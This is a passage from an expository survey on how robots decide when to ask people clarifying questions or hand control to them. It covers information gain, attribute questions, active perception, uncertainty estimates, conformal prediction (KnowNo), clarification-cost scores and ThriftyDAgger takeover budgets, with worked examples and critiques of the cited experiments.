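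Her "no" is harder to interpret. She may want the painkillers, or she may want the heart tablets and have noticed that the robot is pointing at something else. In the first case the robot should look for the painkillers, and in the second it should read the labels again. It can find out which case applies by asking her what is in the bottle it is pointing at, but only if its software keeps separate probabilities for what she wants and what each object is, instead of combining them into a single score for "this is the target".

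### Choosing what to ask

Pointing at one object after another is slow when there are many candidates. Suppose a robot must choose among four equally likely mugs: a large and a small blue one, and a large and a small white one. If it points at each in turn, it has a one-in-four chance of finishing after one question and the same chance of finishing after two. Otherwise it finishes after the third, since a "no" leaves only the last mug. The average is 1 × ¼ + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ½ = 2.25 questions. If it asks "Is it blue?" and then "Is it large?", it always needs exactly two. With eight mugs, the averages are 4.375 for pointing and 3 for questions that halve the set each time.

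*Information gain* expresses this difference as a number. The robot's uncertainty, or entropy, is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each candidate and the sum runs over all of them. Four equally likely mugs give an entropy of 2 bits. The gain from a question is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after the answer. "Is it blue?" always leaves two mugs, with an entropy of 1 bit, so it gains 1 bit. Pointing at one mug gains only 0.81 bits, because three times in four the answer is "no" and three mugs remain.

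Pointing becomes the better way to ask when one mug is already much more likely than the others. If that mug has a probability of 70% and the other three have 10% each, pointing at the likeliest mug first takes 1.5 questions on average, while asking about two attributes still takes 2. Pointing also gains more information from the first question, 0.88 bits against 0.72 for an attribute that the likeliest mug shares with one other.

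*Interactive Robotic Grasping with Attribute-Guided Disambiguation* (Yang, Lou and Choi, 2022) describes a robot arm that can ask both kinds of question. A neural network scores how well each object matches the spoken command and estimates its colour and position. The robot then uses a POMDP to choose between grasping the likeliest object, pointing at it and asking, or asking something like "what is the color of the target, red or green?" The reward is 1 for a correct grasp and -1 for a wrong one. Pointing carries a penalty of 0.3, and an attribute question only 0.1 because the arm doesn't have to move. The robot can therefore choose a question with a lower penalty over a slightly more informative one, which it would not do if it considered only information gain.

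The researchers tested it with deliberately ambiguous commands and eight to ten objects on a table.

| Method | Right object in 70 trials | Questions per trial |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 32 | 0 |
| Brown model, pointing only | 57 | 3.20 |
| Attribute questions and pointing | 64 | 2.03 |

The difference of seven trials between the last two rows could be due to chance. The commands also contained no pointing gestures, which the Brown model would normally use. The reduction of more than one question per trial is consistent with the mug example and, judging by the arithmetic, would grow with more objects. On photographs, attribute questions also cut planning time from about 4 seconds to 0.03, because the Brown model evaluates pointing at every object, while the newer planner evaluates only the most likely.

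Questions about an object's attributes, such as "is it blue?", help less when the person can see the table. *Remote Object Fetching with Descriptive Question Asking* (Brennan, 2019), a Brown undergraduate thesis, describes a robot that could ask these questions as well as point. In a test with three people, exchanges took 63, 57 and 62 seconds with attribute questions and 29, 33 and 91 seconds without them. People who could see the objects described the one they wanted precisely enough without prompting. Brennan therefore moved to a case where the person is in another room and can't know which details distinguish one bowl from the rest. Fifteen people each used a web page to ask a simulated robot for three bowls, and it chose correctly in 36 of 45 exchanges.

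Many of the failures happened because the person answered one question just as the program started the next, and the program took the answer as a reply to the new question. To avoid this error, a robot that stores the last question, as the Brown model does, must also check when the answer began.

The POMDPs of Whitney and of Yang both assume that people answer truthfully 99% of the time, and Yang and colleagues asked participants to answer as consistently as possible. If that figure is too high, the robot stops asking too soon. With the four mugs and two attribute questions, a robot that assumes 99% reliability will calculate a 98% chance that it has found the right mug. If it receives only 90% of the answers correctly, it will be right 81% of the time. Pointing at each mug in turn would find the right one 79% of the time.

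### Questions that are easy to answer

Some informative questions are hard to answer. A person may remember that a book was red but not whether it was larger than the one beside it. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) therefore had 1,200 people look at a picture of an object, close the picture, and rank the object's attributes by how memorable and useful they were. Text ranked first for books, drinks and snacks, colour for cups and rubbish bins, and shape for stuffed toys, which had no text. Size ranked last in every category.

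Their program uses a vision-language model to list the colour, size, shape, text, material and illustrations of each candidate. It then chooses the attribute with the highest information gain. If several tie, it takes the one that people ranked as easiest. Ties are common in small sets, since colour and text both have the maximum gain if every book has a different colour and title. The model then writes the question, such as whether the person wants the red, orange or white book.

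The researchers compared this method with two simpler uses of the same model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, on 120 photographed scenes. Online participants answered one question from each method and ranked the three by ease.

| How the program chose its question | Right object after one answer | Average ease rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Model wrote any question | 79.4% | 2.67 |
| Model chose one attribute | 73.7% | 1.97 |
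| Information gain, then ease | 88.5% | 1.36 |

Restricting the model to one attribute made its questions easier but less successful, so brevity alone doesn't explain the gain. However, the comparison doesn't include a version that uses information gain without the ease ranking, so the 88.5% may come almost entirely from choosing an attribute that separates the objects. The design also gives ease very little weight. The robot would ask about material if that gained 1.6 bits and colour gained 1.5, even though people find material much harder to remember. It could multiply each gain by the chance of a correct answer, but somebody would have to measure that chance for each attribute.

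The test conditions were simpler than those a working robot would face. Terashima and colleagues removed objects that the model had failed to detect, used scenes in which one good question was enough, and did not test follow-up questions. They did use answers from real people instead of assuming that every answer was correct.

### Looking again before asking

A question wastes the person's time if the robot could find the answer by moving its camera. *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* distinguishes what the robot can learn by looking, such as the text on the back of a box, from what only the user can say, such as which of three visible medicines to bring. The robot arm has a camera on its hand, and after each picture a vision-language model chooses to take another view, ask a question or select an object.

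The researchers tested four methods once each in nine scenes, for a total of 36 trials. In five scenes, the first view hid a detail such as a letter or a volume number. In two, all the medicines were visible, but it was unclear which one the user wanted. In the last two, the requested medicine was outside the first view.

| Method | Hidden detail (5) | Unknown wish (2) | Object out of view (2) |
|---|---|---|---|
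| Looks again, asks if needed | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Chooses from the first view, never asks | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Asks about one candidate at a time | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Asks the user to choose from a list | 5 | 2 | 0 |

In the five scenes with a hidden detail, the robot looked again instead of asking the one question that each of the asking methods needed, but this wasn't always worthwhile. To find the volume number on one of two books with the same title, it took 16 new views when a single question would have been enough. If each view took five seconds, the camera would move for 80 seconds to save the user one short answer. The paper counts views and questions but doesn't assign a weight to either, so the robot has no rule for when to stop looking and ask.

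When the medicine was out of view, the robot had to look again to find it. In one of these scenes, the robots with fixed cameras asked about the boxes they could see, and the user accepted one of those boxes even though the requested one wasn't there. A list of candidates should therefore include "none of these". The robot that could move its camera said it couldn't see the requested medicine. When the user repeated the name, the robot searched further and found the medicine.

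The scoring was more generous in one of the scenes where the user's wish was unknown. The robot named three medicines, and the user asked for one that treats stomach and intestinal problems. Both the probiotic and the digestive tablets fit that description, but the trial still counts as correct because the researchers defined the target by the user's answer. Each method was run only once per scene, so the table shows what each method can do in principle but can't be used to estimate how often it would succeed. The paper also leaves out cases where the user's answer conflicts with what the camera shows, and a robot handing out medicine would most need a rule for those cases.

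### Checking whether the recognition is right

Before a robot can decide to look again, it has to detect that it may have misidentified an object. In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) estimate this uncertainty from outside the recognition model. They give the example of a robot that mistakes disinfectant for hairspray. The model's own confidence score may reflect the same mistake.

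Their method keeps a large set of labelled pictures on which the vision-language model has already made predictions. For a new request, it searches this set for cases with similar wording and similar-looking objects, and counts how often the model was right on them, giving closer matches more weight. As a simplified example, if the model was right on six of ten similar cases, the robot estimates that the new prediction has about a 60% chance of being correct, regardless of the model's own confidence. The researchers then calibrate these estimates.

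The method also distinguishes two reasons for doubt. The set may contain many similar cases on which the model often failed, or too few similar cases to predict how the model will do. A new brand of medicine would probably fall into the second group. On one set of photographs, the method raised the accuracy of a model called Molmo only from 78.3% to 79.6%, but a measure of how well the scores separate right matches from wrong ones rose from 69.5 to 80.9. The second gain is more useful for a robot that can ask.

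By contrast, prompting another model, Qwen2.5-VL, to output its own confidence scores was hardly better than choosing at random which objects to ask about, because the model gave similar scores to several objects in the same picture.

The robot in the main experiment could ask an open question, ask about a particular object, grasp a target or remove an obstacle. In one version, a planner looks up to three steps ahead. Grasping a target earns 5 points, grasping a wrong object loses 5 and asking any question loses 2. If only one object is in doubt and the person always answers correctly, asking is worthwhile only when the robot is between 40% and 60% sure that the object is a target. Above 60%, it does better on average by grasping at once. That threshold may be acceptable for toys on a table, but not for disinfectant. If a wrong grasp lost 50 points, the robot should ask until it was 96% sure.

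The researchers gave a Fetch robot, a wheeled machine with one arm, instructions such as "pick all medical objects" in ten scenes of seven objects each. This gave 70 trials per method. A human evaluator, whom they assumed to be reliable, answered the questions.

| Method | Wrong match between words and object | Other failures |
|---|---|---|
| Planner, Qwen writes the questions | 8 | 2 |
| Simple threshold, Qwen writes the questions | 9 | 2 |
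| Simple threshold, GPT-5.1 writes the questions | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 decides, with the same perception software | 28 | 3 |
| GPT-5.1 decides alone | 26 | 3 |

GPT-5.1 is no longer a leading model, but the comparison within the table is still informative. It failed 29 to 31 times when it decided whether to ask, but only twice when an outside uncertainty estimate was used to decide and the model only worded the question. Planning ahead made almost no difference, while changing the model that wrote the questions cut failures from 11 to 2. A designer with limited time should probably work on the uncertainty estimate and the wording before building an elaborate planner.

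Zhang and colleagues also demonstrated a sequence in which the robot lifts the doubtful object, holds it up to the camera and has a vision-language model check it. If the result is still uncertain or shows a mismatch, the robot asks a human. Lifting could help with a bottle whose label faces the wall, since moving the camera might not bring the label into view. The researchers only demonstrated the sequence and gave no success rates. If the model approves the wrong bottle with high confidence, the robot doesn't ask the person. Since the model can still be wrong after a closer look, the sequence should end with a human check whenever a mistake would be serious.

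### Showing all the candidates

A robot can also show the person every object it is considering. In *Interactively Picking Real-World Objects with Unconstrained Spoken Language Instructions* (Hatori, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2017), a robot arm picks from more than a hundred household items in four boxes. If the best-scoring object doesn't beat the others by a set margin, the program highlights all the close candidates on a screen and asks the person to say more. The reply can be anything that narrows the choice, such as "the orange one". The highlights can also reveal a recognition error, for example if the person asks for a tissue box and the screen highlights a sponge.

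*A Comparison of Visualisation Methods for Disambiguating Verbal Requests in Human-Robot Interaction* (Sibirtseva, Kontogiorgos and colleagues, 2018) tested where to put the highlights. Twenty-nine people asked a robot for Lego blocks by colour and shape. The candidate blocks were highlighted on a monitor beside the table, with light projected onto the table, or in a headset that added virtual markings to the scene. Average error rates were 2% with the monitor, 1% with the projector and 4% with the headset, whose narrow field of view sometimes cut off part of the table. The time per request didn't differ significantly. Twenty-five of the 29 people preferred the projector.

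A projector is therefore a good choice for a fixed workbench, but a robot that moves from room to room would have to carry one. The researchers didn't compare the displays with pointing or spoken questions, so the experiment can't show whether highlighting an object works better than asking "this one?" A hidden person interpreted what participants said, so the error rates exclude the speech-recognition mistakes that made extra questions risky for the Brown robot.

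### Questions that pay off later

The questions described so far all served the current request. In *Opportunistic Active Learning for Grounding Natural Language Descriptions*, Thomason, Padmakumar and colleagues (2017) tested a robot that also asked about words it might need for later requests. If someone asked for a blue cylinder, this "inquisitive" robot might point at a nearby object and ask whether it was heavy. A second robot asked only about words in the current request.

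Both robots started without knowing any words. Thirty people took part over three rounds, each with new objects to identify. In the first two rounds, the inquisitive robot could ask five questions per exchange and the other robot three. In the last round, both could ask only three questions, all on topic. The inquisitive robot still identified the right object more often. With four objects to choose from, it did better than chance, while the other robot did slightly worse.

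The off-topic questions may not have made the difference, because the inquisitive robot had also asked more questions in the earlier rounds. A fairer test would give both robots the same number of questions. People in the study did tolerate the extra questions. They complained slightly more about the number of questions in the second round, when off-topic ones first became possible, but they rated the inquisitive robot as more fun and more usable.

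An off-topic question helps only if someone later uses the word it asked about. In the last round, people used 70 different descriptive words, 46 of which had appeared in an earlier round. Suppose a question has a burden of 2 and each wrong fetch has a penalty of 10. If knowing the word "heavy" lowers the chance of a wrong fetch by two percentage points, the question reduces the expected penalty by 0.2 each time someone uses the word, so ten such requests offset its burden. In a home, the person who answers would usually get that benefit, but the study had different participants in each round, so early answers improved the robot for other people.

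## A planner that asks when more than one action remains plausible

The Brown robot had to find out which object a person wanted. A robot that plans its own steps may also be unsure what to do with the object. For example, someone may tell a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model asked for the next action may confidently suggest the metal bowl.

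*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) describes KnowNo, a method developed at Princeton University and Google DeepMind. A language model lists possible next actions, and the program removes those that are too unlikely. If one action is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person. KnowNo sets the cutoff using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that turns a model's confidence scores into a *prediction set*, the list of answers that remain plausible at a chosen error rate. The designer chooses that rate instead of estimating the penalties in the expected-cost rule.

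### Planning as a multiple-choice test

The language model receives a text description of the objects in view, the instruction and a few examples from other scenes. It writes four possible next actions that differ in meaning. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", shuffles the list and prompts the model to answer with the letter of the correct option. The probability the model gives each letter is that option's confidence score.

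Scoring single letters instead of whole sentences avoids a bias against long sentences. A language model calculates the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its parts, so long sentences tend to score lower than short ones with the same meaning. Ren and colleagues compared the two methods with a simulated arm that moved blocks and bowls. When the instruction used unusual names for objects, the arm asked for help in 18% of trials with letters and 32% with whole sentences. The rate rose from 69% to 82% for vague positions and from 79% to 100% for vague numbers.

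### Calibration step by step

Before the robot starts work, the designer has to find out how the model's scores relate to its mistakes.

1. Collect N typical requests. Have the model score the options for each one, and have a person mark the right option.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option. The score is low if the model favoured the right option and high if it favoured another.
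3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at rank ⌈(N + 1)(1 − e)⌉, where e is the allowed error rate and the brackets mean rounding up. Call this value q.
4. For each new request, keep every option with a confidence of at least 1 − q.

In an invented example, a designer has 19 cases and allows an error rate of 10%. The rank is (19 + 1) × 0.9 = 18, so q is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the planner keeps options with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. The results for two new requests, each with four options for simplicity, are as follows.

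| | Confidence in the four options | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Put the bowl in the microwave" | 0.48, 0.35, 0.12, 0.05 | 2 | asks |
| "Bring me the apple" | 0.90, 0.06, 0.03, 0.01 | 1 | acts |

This works even though nobody has marked the right option for a new request, so its score is unknown. If the request comes from the same source as the 19 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among all 20 scores. It therefore has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of being among the 18 smallest. In that case, the score is at most q, so the right option has a confidence of at least 1 − q and stays on the list.

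This argument holds even if the confidence scores are inaccurate. A worse model gets a higher q and so a lower threshold. If q were 0.9 in the example, the threshold would be 0.1, and the microwave request would keep three options instead of two. A poor model can therefore reach the same target as a good one, but the robot will ask more often.

A lower target error rate requires more calibration cases. With a target of 1% and 19 cases, the formula gives rank 20, but there are only 19 cases to rank, so the robot would have to keep every option and always ask. It needs at least 99 cases before it can rule anything out at that rate. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases per experiment, and labelling them took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. They suggest that a household robot could collect its cases from its owner. The owner would have to answer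 many questions before calibration could reduce how often the robot asks.

When more than one option remains, the program turns them into a question. If a robot sorting food by a person's taste can't decide which plate the peanut butter belongs on, it asks, "Do you like peanut butter or not?" In the kitchen experiment, a language model wrote the questions from the prediction set.

### What the guarantee covers

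The 90% in the example is an average over both new requests and possible sets of calibration cases. An unlucky set of 19 can contain mostly easy requests and produce a threshold that is too strict. With about one set in twelve, the robot would keep the right option less than 80% of the time. Ren and colleagues correct for this by calibrating to a higher rate than the one they want. With 400 cases, a designer who wants to be 99% sure of reaching 85% has to aim for about 89%.

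An average can also hide poor results on one kind of request. If four requests in five are about drinks and the rest are about medicine, a robot could keep the right option for 98% of drink requests but only 58% of medicine requests and still reach 90% overall.

KnowNo also does not account for how bad a mistake would be. Suppose two medicine bottles have scores of 0.75 and 0.25. With a threshold of 0.3, the robot brings the first bottle without asking. If those scores were true probabilities, the robot would ask under the expected-cost rule, given the medicine penalties and the better helper from the kitchen example. The designer could calibrate medicine requests separately with a lower error rate, but would then need enough cases involving only medicine.

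The guarantee rests on several assumptions that the calibration itself can't check:

- New requests have to resemble the calibration cases, so the promised rate may not hold in a new kitchen or with a new user.
- The right option has to be on the list. The fifth option takes care of this formally, since "an option not listed here" is correct whenever the other four are wrong, but the person then has to supply the action.
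- The text given to the model has to describe the scene correctly. If the detector reports the metal bowl as plastic, the model may keep one wrong option and never ask.
- The person has to answer correctly. A robot that asks about 67% of requests could lose up to 6.7 percentage points of success if people gave a wrong answer one time in ten.
- The robot has to be able to carry out the chosen action.

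Ren and colleagues also aim to keep help to a minimum. Their method minimises the average number of options in the prediction set, but only if the model's scores are true probabilities. This does not necessarily minimise the number of questions. If two requests leave one and three options, the average is two and the robot asks once. If both leave two options, the average is still two, but the robot asks twice. Ren and colleagues suggest maximising the number of one-option sets as future work.

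KnowNo can also keep only one option when the instruction is ambiguous. In one kitchen scene, the instruction was to put the soda in the drawer, but there were two drawers. KnowNo kept only the top drawer, which happened to be right. The researchers attribute this to the model's bias towards top drawers. If the person had wanted the middle drawer, the robot would have used the wrong one without asking.

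### Tasks with several steps

Errors accumulate when a task has several steps. If the robot keeps the right option 90% of the time at each of five independent steps, it has a 59% chance of keeping it at all five. In practice the steps aren't independent, because each action changes what the robot faces next, so the argument about ranks no longer holds.

KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration case. The task's score is 1 minus the lowest confidence the model gave the right action at any step. If those confidences were 0.9, 0.45 and 0.8, the score would be 0.55. The designer finds q from these scores as before, and the robot applies the same threshold at every step, without needing to know what comes later. If the right action with the lowest confidence passes the threshold, all the other right actions pass too, so the promised rate applies to the complete task.

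Calibration assumes that every earlier step in a task was correct. The guarantee still holds, because a task counts as a failure once the robot takes a wrong step, whatever happens next.

Some requests have more than one acceptable answer. If someone asks for a cola, either Coke or Pepsi may do. Calibration then uses the acceptable option with the highest confidence, which ensures that the prediction set contains at least one acceptable option at the promised rate. But the robot still asks which cola to bring when both remain in the set. The expected-cost rule would avoid this question, because bringing either one would lose nothing.

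### The experiments of 2023

Ren and colleagues compared KnowNo with simpler ways of deciding when to ask. One, called Simple Set, adds options in order of confidence until their total confidence exceeds the target. For the microwave request and a 90% target, it would keep three options, since the first two add up to only 0.83. Another method repeats the multiple-choice test 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counts the answers. A third has the language model write its own list of possible options, and a fourth has it state whether it is certain. The last method never asks for help.

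In simulation, each method had 200 trials for each of the three kinds of vague instruction, with a target success rate of 85%. KnowNo came closest to the target overall. Having the model write its own list worked worst, with 35% success on instructions with vague positions. Running the model 20 times did well at some settings but took 20 times the computation. Sometimes none of the 20 runs chose the right option, so a stricter target couldn't recover that option.

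The researchers then used real robots. An arm sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's tastes, only some of which the model knew. In an office kitchen, a mobile robot fetched objects, put them in drawers or threw them away. To make the comparison fair, the researchers adjusted Simple Set so that it planned as successfully as KnowNo in simulation.

| Task and method | Right plan | Task completed | How often the robot asked |
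|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of requests |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of requests |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | 0 |

KnowNo's planning success rates were close to its targets, and it asked for help 14 percentage points less often than Simple Set in both settings. In the sorting task, it still asked at least once in 92% of its 50 trials, and it sorted the three toys correctly about three quarters of the time. Many of these questions were unavoidable because the researchers had withheld some of the person's preferences, which the model could not have worked out by reasoning.

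The kitchen results also show that the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in carrying out a plan. The mobile robot's plans were right 87% of the time, but it carried out only about 86% of its actions successfully, so it completed 76% of its tasks, below the target of 85%. In the sorting task, the researchers reduced such problems in advance. The detector confused dark items such as the peanut butter and the meat patty, so they didn't put those on the table together. They also stuck clear tape on the doughnut and the waffle to give the suction gripper a smooth surface. These choices were sensible for testing a planner, but the sorting results don't show much about how well a robot would recognize and grip objects without them.

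Most of the experiments used Google's PaLM 2. When the researchers replaced it with GPT-3.5 for the kitchen requests, without running the robot, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the rate of questions rose from 67% to 86%. GPT-3.5 was biased towards the options labelled D and E regardless of their content, so the calibration kept more options to compensate. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably need less help with the same requests.

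### Errors in perception

KnowNo's text description leaves out any doubt about what the robot has seen. In *Know Where You're Uncertain When Planning with Multimodal Foundation Models*, Bhatt, Yang and colleagues (2024) score this doubt separately from doubt about the plan. They tested their method on driving, using a model that takes camera images as input.

KnowNo's conformal calculation starts from an error rate and finds which answers to keep. For perception, the program instead finds the error rate at which only the most likely answer would remain, then subtracts that rate from 1 to get a score for the image. If the score is below 0.7, the vehicle looks again without asking a person, by turning its camera, switching to another camera or taking a new picture after a short delay. On 50 driving scenes, looking again raised the average score from 0.842 to 0.936.

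Bhatt and colleagues treat this score as a lower bound on the chance that the model identified the objects correctly. This claim is too strong, because conformal prediction guarantees an error rate only if the designer chose that rate before seeing the image. Suppose a classifier with two possible answers has confidence spread evenly between 90% and 100%, but is right only half the time, whatever its confidence. On an image where its confidence is 99%, the method would give a score of about 0.95, although the chance of a right answer is 50%. So a higher score after looking again is weaker evidence than a higher rate of correct identifications would be.

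The check on plans is easier to interpret. It estimates whether a plan obeys ten traffic rules, such as waiting for pedestrians. After further training, the model broke a rule in 4 of the 50 scenes. All four plans scored below the threshold of 0.7, so a vehicle that held back low-scoring plans would not have carried them out. A designer would also need to know how many good plans score below the threshold, because each time the vehicle holds one back, it waits needlessly or, if it can ask, asks a person an unnecessary question.

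A simpler way to include perception in the guarantee is to calibrate the whole chain from image to action. *CPNav* (2026) applies conformal prediction to the scores that a vision-language model gives to navigation actions when a robot searches for an object. If the calibration cases include the camera images, an image that the model misreads produces a high nonconformity score, which lowers the score any action needs to count as plausible. The guarantee then covers mistakes in perception as well as in planning, as long as the robot makes them about as often in use as in calibration.

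A robot can also plan around an uncertain observation. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) keeps a vision-language model's outputs as probabilities and uses conformant planning, which looks for one plan that works in every situation the robot considers possible. If a bowl could be in either of two cupboards, such a plan might check both. The robot then doesn't need to ask where the bowl is, but this doesn't help if it can't tell which bowl the person wants.

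The home robot in Oyama, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025), *Take That for Me*, handles requests such as "Bring me that cup" when neither the user nor the cup is in its camera's view. The robot uses microphones to estimate where the voice came from, then turns to see where the person is pointing. It compares the gesture and the words with a stored map of objects. It also uses the speaker's choice of Japanese word for "that", which depends on whether the object is near the listener or far from both speaker and listener.

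The program passes the five most likely objects to GPT-4o, which either names one or asks a question. The robot has to choose after one answer, even if it is still unsure. Compared with a version that couldn't locate sounds or ask questions, it identified the object about 1.3 times as often when it could see the user and twice as often when it couldn't. These figures combine the effects of locating sounds and asking questions. GPT-4o decides when to ask without calibration, so the designer can't set a target success rate, which KnowNo allows.

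### Changed conditions and fewer questions

If conditions change after calibration, the robot may keep the right option less often, and the possible drop depends on the size of the change. Suppose the change alters the probability of any event by at most 5 percentage points. A robot calibrated for 90% will then still keep the right option at least 85% of the time, and a designer who wants 90% under the new conditions can calibrate for 95%. *When Environments Shift* (2026) applies robust conformal prediction, which builds in an allowance of this general kind, to planning in changed environments. The allowance lowers the threshold for keeping an option, so the robot asks more questions. Someone must also estimate how much conditions will change, which is hard for a kitchen the robot has never entered.

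In *CoFineLLM*, Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) try to reduce the number of questions by accounting for the prediction set while training the model. They add a penalty when the set contains both the right action and the highest-scoring wrong one. The penalty is proportional to the amount by which the wrong action's score exceeds the threshold. In the microwave example, the wrong option scores 0.35 and the threshold is 0.3, so that amount is 0.05. If the right action isn't in the set, the training concentrates on raising its score. The program recalculates the threshold at intervals because the scores change as the model learns.

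In a simulated test, Gemma 3, a small model with one billion parameters, moved keys, balls and boxes around a grid. At a target of 95%, the untrained model asked for help at every step. Ordinary training on the task cut this to 12.7% of steps, and the new penalty cut it further to 9.7%. The share of missions completed without any question rose from 41.2% to 49.8%. Ordinary training accounted for most of the reduction in requests for help.

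The target mattered more than the penalty. Both trained models produced a correct plan, with help, in 98.7% of missions, so they asked for help more often than a 95% target required. When Wang and colleagues lowered the target to 85%, their model asked at only 1% of steps and still planned correctly in 97% of missions. A designer should therefore measure how often a model plans correctly at a given target before accepting how often it asks.

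They then tested the model on a different grid, with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars, without recalibrating it. Over 80 missions, it planned correctly in 98.1% and asked for help at 6% of steps. The model with ordinary training planned correctly in 95.1% and asked at 11.7% of steps. Both stayed above the target, although this wasn't guaranteed. But the new grid was smaller, and the model with ordinary training needed no help in 58.9% of missions, compared with 41.2% on the original grid. The new missions were probably easier, so the test doesn't show how the models would perform in harder conditions.

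*Introspective Planning* (2024) has the model explain what the instruction leaves open before it scores the options. In the paper's examples, with a target of 85%, KnowNo oversteps in one scene and asks too much in another, while the version with explanations keeps a more suitable list of options. With the two drawers, first writing that the instruction doesn't name a drawer could make the model less likely to favour the top one.

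### Scoring the decision to ask

KnowNo treats each task separately, so it may ask the same person the same thing every morning. *PACT* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a household robot that helps a person over several days and keeps a record of earlier answers. Each simulated day has twelve one-hour steps. At each step, the robot works out what the person is trying to do and then what help they need. It can ask about either before acting, but only a limited number of times per day.

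To compare methods, the researchers use a score they call Clarification Utility:

U = accuracy ÷ (1 + questions per step)

Accuracy is the share of steps at which the robot gave the right help. A second score also counts questions. It divides the number of correct steps by the total number of steps and questions, so each question counts as an extra step without the right help. A robot that is right at 80 of 100 steps has an accuracy of 0.80, but if it asks 25 questions, its second score is 80/125, or 0.64.

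A study by He and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding when to ask with several versions that never asked. The methods that asked generally understood the person's needs better, especially when the tasks were open-ended. Two trained methods had the best overall balance between accuracy and the number of questions. One learned by trial and error from rewards, and the other learned to defer to the person when acting alone seemed too risky. Both often asked a lot at first and less once they had built up a history. A language model given two examples of when to ask was also highly accurate, but it asked more often than any other method. A version that reasoned about its own uncertainty had high utility on several later days but lower accuracy on average.

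These results come from simulations of ten people in five homes, and the simulated people always answered according to their true intentions. Real people would sometimes misunderstand the question or change their minds. They might also get tired of a robot that asks most of its questions in the first few days, when they are deciding whether to keep it.

The score has a more basic limit. He and colleagues point out that it gives every question the same cost, but it also leaves out the cost of a mistake. Compare two invented systems:

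| | Accuracy | Questions per step | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| System B | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.64 |

System B ranks higher whether a mistake means bringing the wrong mug or the wrong medicine, but weighing mistakes directly against questions makes the choice depend on how serious a mistake is. Over 100 steps, System A makes 20 fewer mistakes than System B and asks 40 more questions, so System A is the better choice whenever a mistake is more than twice as bad as a question.

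The formula also heavily penalizes frequent questions. A robot that asks at every step can't score above 0.5, even if the answers prevent every mistake. A robot that is right 60% of the time without help would therefore score lower if it asked at every step and made no mistakes.

The trained methods in PACT don't have this flaw, because their training counts mistakes. The method that defers to the person asks when its estimated need for help exceeds the cost of a question divided by the cost of an error. If those costs are 2 and 100, it asks when the estimate is above 2%. This is close to the expected-cost rule with a helper who is always right. The researchers leave the costs out only when they compare the finished systems.

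In KnowNo's kitchen tests, asking for help cut the share of wrong plans from 38% to 13% and took 67 questions per 100 requests. That is worthwhile if a wrong plan is worse than having to answer about 2.7 questions, as it surely is when the plan would put a metal bowl in a microwave. Yet KnowNo ranks below the robot that never asked when the share of correct plans is divided by one plus the number of questions per request. Counting one question for each request that needed help, KnowNo scores 0.87/1.67, or 0.52, while the robot that never asked scores 0.62.

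## Trained robot controllers that hand over to a person

KnowNo's questions help a robot choose an action, but the robot may still be unable to carry it out. In the kitchen tests, about one action in seven failed. If the robot's arm keeps closing its gripper beside the cup, a spoken answer is little help, and someone has to take the controls and move the arm.

Many robots now move under a trained policy, a neural network that turns camera images or joint positions directly into movements. In *imitation learning*, a person operates the robot through a task many times, and the policy learns to copy the recordings. The policy tends to fail when a small error takes the robot somewhere the person never took it, because no recording shows how to recover. In *interactive* imitation learning, a person takes over when the robot gets into difficulty and guides it out, and the policy then trains on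 the recording of that recovery. A takeover can therefore rescue the current task and prevent later requests for help. Designers disagree about who should decide when a takeover begins.

### A robot with a budget for asking

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, leave the decision to the robot, which runs two tests at every time step.

The first checks for unfamiliar situations. The program trains several copies of the policy, each on a different random sample of the recordings. In a familiar situation, the copies propose similar movements. If one would move the gripper left and another right, the recordings probably contain nothing like the current situation.

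The second test checks for likely failure. Some situations are familiar but hard, such as fitting a ring over a peg, where a few millimetres can determine whether the robot succeeds. A separate network estimates the chance that the policy will finish the task from its current state, giving slightly less weight to success that is further in the future. The risk is 1 minus this estimate. The robot asks a person to take over if either the disagreement or the risk exceeds its limit.

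The person keeps control until the risk has fallen below a second, lower limit and the policy would move much as the person is moving. The gap between the two limits helps prevent control from switching back and forth too often, much as a thermostat turns heating on and off at different temperatures to avoid constant switching.

The designer specifies how often the robot may ask, for example at 1% of time steps, and the program automatically sets each limit so that 1% of the situations the robot has already met exceed it. Because the tests for unfamiliarity and risk are each allowed the full 1%, the robot can ask nearly twice as often as the designer specified. In the main simulation, unfamiliar situations triggered requests at 1.15% of steps and risk at another 0.79%.

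A budget is easier to state than the penalties in the expected-cost rule, but it doesn't account for how likely or serious a failure is. A robot that almost never fails and one that fails half the time both ask about the worst 1% of their situations. A robot can also ask more often than the budget allows in a new kitchen, where far more than 1% of situations may exceed the limits set in the old one.

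### The cost of switching

A person who takes over has to stop other work, see what has gone wrong and find the controls. Hoque and colleagues include this in their measure of burden:

B = C(L + I)

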